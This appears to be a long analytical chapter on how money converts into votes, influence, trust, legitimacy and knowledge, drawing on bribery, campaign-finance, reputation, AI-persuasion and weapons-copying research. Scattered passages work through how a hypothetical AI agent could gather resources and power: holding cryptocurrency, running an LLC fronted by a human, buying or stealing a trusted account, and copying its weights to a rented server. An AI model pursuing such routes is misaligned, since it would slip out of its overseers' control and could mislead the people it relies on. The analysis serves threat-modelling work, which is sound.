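Some blocks make a forbidden trade more expensive without ending it. Suppose an official would sell a building permit for $10,000 if that were legal. If a bribe has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost him $200,000 in lost salary and pension, he needs at least 10,000 + 0.2 × 200,000 = $50,000 to make the sale worthwhile. The law has raised his minimum price fivefold, but a developer who stands to make millions may still pay it.

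The secret ballot instead deters the buyer, who can't check how the seller voted, so even a very cheap vote is a bad purchase. Satz mentions this as one rationale for secrecy. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) reports that American presidential campaigns of the 1880s and 1890s spent about three times as large a share of national income as typical campaigns since. It links the fall to reforms that included the secret ballot. But new rules on government jobs and campaign finance came in the same period, so the fall can't be credited to the ballot alone.

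A black market is likely where demand is strong and no substitute exists. In Britain in the 1820s, medical schools could legally dissect only the bodies of executed murderers. Roth recounts that they got most of their bodies from "resurrection men", who sold corpses illegally. The Anatomy Act of 1832 greatly expanded the legal supply.

Barter may be acceptable where a sale is not. In the United States a patient can't buy a kidney. But if her husband is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type, the couple can swap with another couple in the same position, so that each patient receives a kidney from the other's partner. Roth helped to design programmes that arrange such swaps. Barter is sometimes rejected too. Officials in Boston turned down a school admissions procedure that would have let two children in effect trade the priority each had at a sibling's school, although both would have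 got a place they preferred.

Money has its own lawful substitutes for many forbidden purchases.

| Forbidden purchase | What money can often buy instead |
|---|---|
| A citizen's vote | Advertisements that may persuade her |
| A judge's verdict | A better lawyer |
| An official's decision | A lobbyist who used to work with the official |
| Exemption from military service | A university course, where students can postpone service |

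The permitted substitutes are less certain to work than the forbidden purchases, because a lawyer may lose and an advertisement may persuade nobody. Walzer would block some of these substitutes as well. In an interview in *The Free Market and Morality*, he says that money should not buy political influence, justice in the courts or places at elite universities. He thinks money would be harmless if it bought only rare books and gourmet dinners.

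### What campaign money buys

The United States forbids bribery but lets people spend large sums on elections, so it is a good place to see how well election spending substitutes for bribes. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why, if donations buy policy, donors give so little. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending $2 trillion a year. Defence companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, and the companies received about $134 billion in procurement contracts.

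One earlier estimate that Ansolabehere and colleagues cite implies that $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, a return of about $26,000 on each dollar. If such returns were available, companies would rush to donate. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), the usual vehicle for collecting donations and passing them to candidates. Only 4% of PAC donations to candidates for Congress were at or near the legal limit of $10,000, and the average was $1,700, so the limit can't have held most donors back.

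Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC money changes how members of Congress vote. In three out of four instances, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's side. They then analyzed the voting scores that the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members from 1978 to 1994. In the most common type of model, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing the member with one from the other party changed it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

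"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most political giving resembles giving to charity. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 in the 2000 elections, which is too little to buy any private benefit. The executives of 12 large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income that went to campaigns.

But a weak correlation between donations and votes can hide a real effect, as Kalla and Broockman explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. If donors ignore their firm allies and use money to win over some doubtful legislators, the legislators who received money might still vote with the donors less often than the allies who received none. Donors also give to people who already agree with them, which can make the effect of money look larger than it is.

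Kalla and Broockman avoided both problems with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal organisation CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its local members, who wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given money to political campaigns. The researchers sorted them into groups of three similar offices and chose one office from each group at random. The email to that office described the visitors as donors, and the emails to the others called them constituents.

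| Who met the visitors | Offices told "donors" (64) | Offices told "constituents" (127) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Visitors described as donors were more likely to meet someone senior, but no more likely to get a meeting. The percentages in the top row represent eight and three offices, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, although a gap that large would seldom arise by chance. The emails didn't say that the visitors had donated to the legislator whose office they contacted, so an office might have hoped for a first donation or wanted to keep them from funding an opponent.

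Getting access to legislators is also very different from changing their decisions. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. Kalla and Broockman say this provides little evidence about whether donations change laws. The experiment and the voting studies are compatible if money buys access more reliably than agreement.

### The AI industry's 2026 campaign

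Most of the voting studies predate 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* let independent groups spend unlimited sums on elections. The AI industry used this freedom in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of committees that wants light federal regulation in place of state laws, had raised more than $125 million by the end of 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival group, Public First, supported candidates who favoured stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

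After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The difference in success rates is weak evidence of which group used its money better, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would probably have won anyway.

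The contested races are more informative.

| Candidate | AI committees' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York, House primary | Leading the Future: $8 million against. Public First: $15 million for | Lost |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: over $4.1 million for | Lost in a strongly Republican state |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina, House | Leading the Future: a six-figure sum for her in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
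| Byron Donalds, Florida, governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for | Won, then supported state AI rules |

(UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a higher figure for Graham because it adds a second committee.)

Bores had written New York's AI law, and his defeat was Leading the Future's most prominent success. But his side spent nearly twice as much and lost, so money alone can't explain the result. The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and NDTV Profit reports that the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

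The Donalds case shows that a donor can help a candidate win and still not get the policy. This may be more likely when the advertising avoids the issue the donor cares about. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes a Leading the Future advertisement in Texas that called its candidate a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI directly. Voters who respond to that message haven't endorsed the network's view of AI regulation, and the winner has no obligation to them on that issue. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

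The network may still get what it paid for, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. The same money therefore probably achieves more when it is spent on blocking. A bill must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, so a few grateful or nervous legislators can be enough to stop it.

### Holding money without owning it

An AI system that had earned $8 million could not have spent it against Bores in its own name. Ownership requires legal personality, which is the capacity to hold property, make contracts and sue. People and companies have it, but AI systems don't. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American appeals court refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler register a copyright with his AI system as the author. The court reasoned in part that a copyright belongs first to the author, and a machine can't own property.

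Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against legal personhood for AI. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning land, financial accounts or digital assets and from serving as company directors. In England and Wales, the Law Commission raised legal personality for some AI systems as a possible future option in a 2025 discussion paper, but did not recommend it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced systems should be able to own property and make contracts, because a system with something to lose would have more reason to trade peacefully with people.

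An AI system can control money without legally owning it. Banks have to identify their customers, so an AI agent normally works through an account opened by a person or company. The account holder owns the balance and can cut the agent off. Cryptocurrency doesn't require a bank or an account holder, since anyone or anything with the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. But the agent can't sue a seller who takes the payment and delivers nothing.

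For many larger purchases, such as a lease on a building, the agent would need a person to sign. That person could take its money and disappear, and again it would have no legal remedy. The agent might have to pay well above the usual fee for someone reliable, or find someone whose loyalty didn't depend on the fee.

A company could serve as a more durable front. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Courts are unlikely to accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. A founder who stays on as a member avoids the problem. She can let the software make every decision while keeping the legal authority to stop it, and the company can open accounts, rent chips and sign leases like any other.

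## Influence, trust and legitimacy

An AI agent needs influence over the person who signs its leases if it wants his lasting loyalty. "Influence" covers at least four things. Attention is having people look or listen. Persuasion is changing what they think or do on a particular matter. Trust is their willingness to rely on someone's word without checking it. Legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a power, that it has a right to be obeyed.

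| | Can someone buy it? | Seize it? | Transfer it? | Store it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes, through advertising | Yes, by hijacking a broadcast | Yes, by selling a mailing list | Hardly |
| Persuasion | Yes, by hiring a good speaker, though he may fail | No, since threats change behaviour more than belief | The argument, but not its effect | For a while |
| Trust | Indirectly, by deserving it or buying a trusted name | Briefly, with a stolen identity | Sometimes, along with a name | For years |
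| Legitimacy | Seldom | The office, but not the belief | Yes, under rules people accept | For generations |

Advertisers who stop paying soon lose their audience, so attention is more like a service than a possession. Trust and legitimacy last much longer, but they depend on what other people believe, so nobody can simply take them.

### Esteem that payment spoils

*States that are essentially by-products* (2016), a chapter in a recent edition of the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, gives a reason to think that money can't buy some of these things directly. Elster describes mental and social states that "can only come about as the by-product of actions undertaken for other ends". His example is spontaneity, because someone who is trying hard to be spontaneous is not being spontaneous. He warns against trying to produce such states on purpose, and thinks it is also a mistake to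 assume, when they occur, that somebody set out to produce them.

Payment can spoil esteem in a similar way. Suppose half the restaurants in a city are good, and honest critics praise 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A diner who reads a rave review can be 82% sure that the restaurant is good (0.45 / 0.55). If she finds out that the owner paid for the review, she has learned nothing from it and is back at 50%. If she knows only that a third of critics take money and praise everything, a rave makes her 67% sure, so the bought reviews have made the honest ones less useful to her too. The owner's purchase, like Bourdieu's symbolic capital, works only while people mistake it for merit.

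Trust isn't quite a by-product in Elster's strict sense, however. People can't fall asleep by trying to, but they can draw the curtains and give up coffee. Similarly, a doctor who wants a town's trust can open a free clinic. Her patients may know she wants their trust and still come to trust her because they got better. Money helped her only by paying for treatment that worked, and earning their trust probably took years. She couldn't have got the same result by giving cash to anyone who promised to trust her.

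### Consent to a nuclear waste site

The best-known evidence that payment can drive out goodwill comes from Switzerland, in Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). The paper starts from the social scientist Richard Titmuss's 1970 argument that paying blood donors makes them less willing to give because it undermines their sense of civic duty. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that a payment would simply add to people's existing goodwill, which implies that a higher price should always bring in more blood.

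Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their area, with and without compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on their paper, gives the results of two surveys. Among 305 residents in one survey, 50.8% would accept the site without compensation, but only 24.6% with it. Among 206 residents in the other, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, and their size made no difference to acceptance.

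If these survey answers are a good guide to behaviour, the conversion rate from money to consent was negative, because offering money reduced consent. But people might act differently if offered real money. The effect also depends on people having some goodwill to lose. Few people work night shifts at a warehouse out of civic duty, so paying them doesn't put them off.

Bolle contrasts crowding out with a rival explanation, a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people take a high price as a sign that what they are getting is bad. A resident might reason that nobody pays $8,700 to put something harmless next door. The difference matters for conversion because the remedies differ. If payment destroys a sense of duty, the government should stop offering it, but if payment makes people suspect danger, the offer might work once scientists whom the residents trust have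 inspected the site. The finding that larger offers did no more harm than small ones counts a little against the suspicion explanation, although any offer at all might be enough to make people suspicious.

Offering money also failed in the United States, although it didn't backfire. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports on a survey of 1,001 Nevada residents about a planned repository at Yucca Mountain. Rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition, even though the largest would have totaled $100,000. Residents' views of the danger depended partly on how much they trusted the Department of Energy to run the repository safely. So the government seems to have needed residents' trust before it could buy their support.

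### Trusted names for sale

Businesses regularly buy and sell reputations. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, call a seller's reputation an important asset, because buyers often use it to choose between sellers.

In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name, which summarises its past performance. His later paper, *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, uses a similar set-up. Customers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, and each seller works for two periods before retiring. Track records belong to names rather than sellers, and a seller can keep a name, invent a new one or buy someone else's.

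Suppose customers pay £90 an hour for a plumber with a spotless record and £70 for an unknown one. Over 1,000 hours of work a year, the good name brings in an extra £20,000. A newcomer would pay several thousand pounds for it, and a retiring plumber no longer needs it, so the retiring plumber sells the name to the newcomer without telling the customers.

Tadelis proves that when customers can't see changes of ownership, there will always be an active market in business names. He also proves that no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names. Roughly, if only good plumbers bought them, customers would trust every such name completely, so bad plumbers would want to buy them too. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. A seller can therefore build a reputation through good work and convert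 it into money by selling the name.

This trade may not be good for customers. Filipovich (2000) finds that, in several model economies, trade in names doesn't improve outcomes and can make them worse. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) models a market in which good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but may earn less from their reputations while they are working. They probably earn less because, as with the restaurant reviews, customers have less reason to rely on any name when some have been sold.

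Trust can sometimes be bought openly. Patients usually know when their dentist has sold the practice, and many stay. They may reason that a buyer who has just paid for a list of patients wants to keep them. Unilever openly bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. Customers kept buying the ice cream, but the arrangement led to years of disputes, and the co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence. The $326 million is also a poor measure of the price of trust, because it also paid for factories, recipes and contracts.

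A thief can use someone else's reputation. Anyone with the password to an online shop can benefit from its ten years of good reviews, at least until cheated customers start leaving bad ones. For an AI agent with no history of its own, buying or stealing such an account could be much quicker than earning trust. But the agent would get only the trust that people place in that shop, which wouldn't be enough to gain control of something like a power station.

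### Why legitimacy makes command cheap

Weber thought that fear, habit and self-interest were too unreliable to support a government on their own, and that rulers therefore try to make their subjects believe in their right to rule. That belief can rest on tradition, as with a king whose ancestors were kings, on the extraordinary personal qualities of a prophet or war hero, or on law, as with an official who won her post under the proper rules.

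The savings can be large. Imagine a city with 100,000 taxpayers, where it costs $200 to pursue each person who doesn't pay. If 95% pay when they receive the bill, the city spends $1 million on enforcement. If only 60% do, it spends $8 million. The difference could be even greater, because inspectors with eight times as many cases will let more people escape, and others who notice may stop paying too.

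The psychologist Tom Tyler looked for this effect in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, illegal parking and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had a right to be obeyed reported breaking the law less often. This belief was a better predictor of their reported behaviour than their estimate of the risk of getting caught. It depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had won their case. Tyler relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and law-abiding people may think better of the police to begin with, so his results don't prove that legitimacy causes obedience.

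Swiss research suggests that fair procedures are also a source of legitimacy. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1996), in *Fair siting procedures*, found that residents were more willing to host an unwanted facility if they accepted the rules for choosing its location, and they accepted essentially the rules they thought fair. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, report that people accept a lottery only if it chooses among efficient options, so they would not accept drawing lots between a safe site and a dangerous one. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, argues that the chance to vote in referendums tends to raise civic virtue and with it tax compliance. Governments can therefore help produce legitimacy by giving other people a say, but a ruler who wants to decide everything himself would have to give up some control.

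Rulers who lack legitimacy have to pay for watchers and guards, and then for people to watch the guards. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of about 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as a larger number of part-time informers. Some of them spied on foreign countries, so the whole bill wasn't for domestic control. The regime still collapsed within weeks once large crowds took to the streets and the leadership didn't order the army to shoot. (Replacing human guards with AI systems could make such rule much cheaper.)

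Legitimacy passes only under rules that people already accept, such as election or inheritance. A colonel who storms the presidential palace gets the building, the treasury and the official seal, but not legitimacy. Many coup leaders promise elections within days, which suggests they know they lack it.

### What compute buys in persuasion

Trust and legitimacy take years to build, but developers can make a language model more persuasive within months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra compute increases a model's persuasiveness. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Most then talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their minds, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement again.

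Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. The return on each additional dollar therefore falls quickly. If costs rise in line with compute, a developer that moves from a $100 million training run to a $1 billion one gains 1.59 points, and the next 1.59 points cost another $9 billion. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had refined with their own methods.

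That refinement, called post-training, mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with about the same amount of training compute differed by 3.50 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain that from size alone. The researchers also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, and had it choose among at least 12 possible replies at every turn. This knowledge of what had worked raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, which had taken about 50 times as much compute to train.

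Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but a fact-checking system rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to have been the cause, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter most, and a model that makes more claims also gets more of them wrong.

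Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. AI was more persuasive than all three groups and beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Forty-three debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

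The AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits and about 37 without them. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

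Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't.

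### A changed answer is not yet trust

The canvassers also competed with Claude Opus 4.6 at raising money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7p. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so the typical ten-minute conversation cost around £2 in participants' time. A charity that paid this for each conversation would get back about 11% of its money, a round-trip loss of 89%, even if the AI cost nothing to run. Real charities might do much better, because they don't pay people to listen and they hope for donors who give every month. But they do have to find people willing to talk for ten minutes, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this, more than the choice of technique,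 is the main obstacle to using AI to change behaviour.

The effects also faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to people who had talked to the debaters, the canvassers, other members of the public or the AI 5 to 10 months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on people who got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that were still present after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants and a short follow-up.

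Even a lasting change of opinion would not be the same as trust. A juror may find a lawyer's argument convincing without being willing to lend him money. The participants in the debate experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and they had no prospect of dealing with it again. To test whether they trusted the AI, the researchers would have had to come back with an unrelated request, give no arguments for it, and choose one that required the participants to give up or risk something, such as signing a lease on the AI's behalf.

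Trust usually grows through repeated dealings, which few experiments have studied. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes a dataset of repeated conversations between people and AI, notes that researchers often measure opinions only once, right after a single conversation. Outside the laboratory, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week without anyone paying them to. If they come to trust those chatbots, the companies that run them will have influence that a new AI agent on a rented server could not quickly match. Those companies can also decide which positions their models argue for.

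## Buying, stealing and absorbing knowledge

An inventor's secret is harder to sell than a retiring plumber's good name, which buyers can inspect without acquiring it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free.

Suppose a chemist offers a paint company a formula that halves drying time. If she describes it, the company's own chemists can make it. If she refuses, the company has to guess its value, and Arrow suggests that it may use the average value of such information in the past. If one formula in ten is worth $1 million and the rest are worthless, that average is $100,000. A chemist who knows that her formula works will probably turn down an offer of $100,000, while one who knows that hers doesn't work will accept it.

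The first sale can also undercut later sales, because the buyer can reproduce the formula at almost no cost and pass it on. The chemist could keep the formula and make the paint herself, but she may have no factory. Arrow notes that the original holder of information is often not the person best able to exploit it.

A patent helps an inventor sell a formula, because she can reveal it and still sue anyone who uses it without paying. Arrow thought such protection could never be complete, because using information productively reveals at least part of it and employees who change jobs take it with them. In his example, someone discovers that a metal resists heat. Another inventor who hears of this and tests related metals is already using the discovery, but no patent law could easily make him pay for it. The price someone gets for knowledge is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

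### Know-how that nobody can write down

Some knowledge can't be handed over in a formula. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, observing that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance, so children learn to ride by trying. To buy tacit knowledge, a company usually has to hire the people who have it or send its own staff to work beside them.

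The buyer also needs some knowledge of its own. A bakery would gain almost nothing from a chip factory's complete manuals. The business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so doing its own research also makes a firm better at learning from others.

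MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, examined how much written knowledge helps in designing nuclear weapons, a field where governments have tried very hard to steal it. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the paper in *Knowing Machines* with a fuller account of the evidence. The first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos allowed for 38 physicists and assistants and five secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

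MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers thought a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. The designers had the fastest computers in the world, but they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosive yield came within 25% of it.

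If written knowledge were enough, countries that obtained another country's design should have been able to copy it quickly.

| Programme | What it had to work from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | First test after four years, slightly longer than the original project took |
| Britain | A manual that scientists who had been at Los Alamos wrote from memory | First test after five years, with a changed design |
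| Pakistan | A proven Chinese design, according to American officials | Several years to master it |
| Iraq | Published research, foreign equipment and relevant software | No bomb by 1991, after about 15 years |

The leader of the Soviet design team said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work. The British had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research, but had more than 5,000 by 1952, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

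These durations are weaker evidence than they look, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. All four programmes also had to produce the nuclear material, which takes years by itself, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Designers who wanted to continue nuclear testing had a reason to stress judgement that only testing teaches, although colleagues who favoured a test ban agreed that this judgement was important. Later programmes also had a great advantage that required no spying, because everyone knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

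An American experiment in the 1960s, however, suggests that tacit knowledge matters less for a design on paper than for a working device. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. In the judgement of the laboratory's experts, they succeeded within about three years. But they never had to build the weapon, and when they proposed a test, Livermore's specialists worked out the result for them.

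Tacit knowledge can also disappear if nobody practises it. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes its weapons designers training successors on simulations to look after weapons they can't test. Even replacing one glue with another in an old warhead made design teams fear that the warhead might not work.

### Why copying weapons became harder

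In 1905 Japan's navy sailed mostly British-built warships. It bought foreign ships, studied their designs and improved on them, and by 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades, but the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16C was no better and cost at least twice as much.

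Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation has become much harder because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Adding parts greatly increases the number of ways they can interfere with one another, since 300 components form about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and they seldom write down everything they learn in the process.

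The tolerances are also very small. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Soviet spies learned how the American navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but the Soviet navy couldn't use that knowledge until it had more accurate milling machines.

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, objects in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that many of the weapons governments worry about, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are much easier to master. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but agrees that the most advanced systems are hard to copy.

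Gilli and Gilli, answering Farley in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), wrote that the United States was still unrivalled in stealth. It had kept this lead even though a Soviet physicist published the basic explanation of stealth in 1962, and China and Russia examined the wreck of an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in the 1990s. Outsiders can't easily check the American lead, because the performance of such aircraft is secret. Still, stolen knowledge seems to be worth most to a country a few steps behind and to lose much of its value at the frontier.

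How hard it is to acquire knowledge also depends on the field. Girishankar (2026) reports that China made progress in AI in 2025 despite limits on its access to chips, but still could not produce a certified jet engine.

### Keeping knowledge after selling it

Selling knowledge, unlike spending money, leaves the seller with what he sold, but it can reduce what he earns from it. Suppose a dye maker has a secret process that costs him $6 a kilo, while his rivals spend $10. He sells 500,000 kilos a year at $10 and makes $2 million. He then licenses the process to one rival for $3 million. His costs and output stay the same, but competition with the rival pushes the price down to $7, and his annual profit from dye drops to $500,000. After two years he has made $4 million, including the licence fee, the same as if he had never sold the licence, and from then on he is worse off. If the process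 leaks to the whole industry, the price falls to $6 and he earns nothing from it.

The seller kept all his knowledge after the sale, so it wasn't a conversion like that of work into heat, which uses up the work. He could have sold the same process ten times or not at all, so knowledge has no fixed exchange rate with money. He lost his lead over the rival, but nobody else gained it, and he can't buy it back. He could pay the rival to stop using the process, but the rival's chemists would still remember how it works.

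Knowledge that gives control over nature keeps more of its value to the holder when shared than knowledge that gives an advantage over other people, though much knowledge does both. A vaccine recipe protects a country's people just as well when every other country has it, while a secret code becomes worthless once the enemy can read it.

### Skill in a file

Today's AI models can learn a skill from examples without anyone putting it into words, but only if text, images or recorded practice capture enough of it, or if the model can learn it by trial and error. In 1995, when many AI systems depended on rules that human experts had to state, MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably called tacit knowledge a major barrier to artificial intelligence.

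A model's skill is tacit in Polanyi's sense, because an engineer can't read the weights and explain how the model translates a poem. But she can copy the file perfectly, whereas the weapons laboratories could not duplicate a designer with ten years' experience, and embodied cultural capital dies with its holder. Weights let people send each other knowledge they can't write down, which was impossible until recently.

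A copied model is useless without chips to run it on. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 670 gigabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can move that in about nine minutes. But the file was too big for the memory of a standard server of the time, which had eight chips of 80 gigabytes each. Running it required a second server or larger chips, and software to divide the work among them. Compressed versions need less memory but may be less capable. An AI agent that copied itself to a rented server would therefore have all its skill there immediately, but its output would depend on how much compute it could pay for, and running two copies on the same chips would not double that output.

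Anyone who stole a company's model weights would get the finished model, but not the training data, the records of failed experiments, or the people building its successor. The stolen model wouldn't improve, so the thief's advantage would shrink as the developer and its competitors released new models.

### What AI researchers cost

AI companies publish many of their methods, and some publish their weights, but they still pay very large sums for people. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years, and that he joined after it doubled the offer to $250 million. If an AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour,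 his $62.5 million a year could have rented about 2,850 chips continuously.

Some companies acquire knowledge by licensing another company's technology and hiring some of its people, without buying the company itself. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. The licence wasn't exclusive, and Google took no stake in the company. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and most of the staff. In December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia made a similar deal with a competitor, Groq, to license its designs and hire its founder. CNBC put the price at $20 billion.

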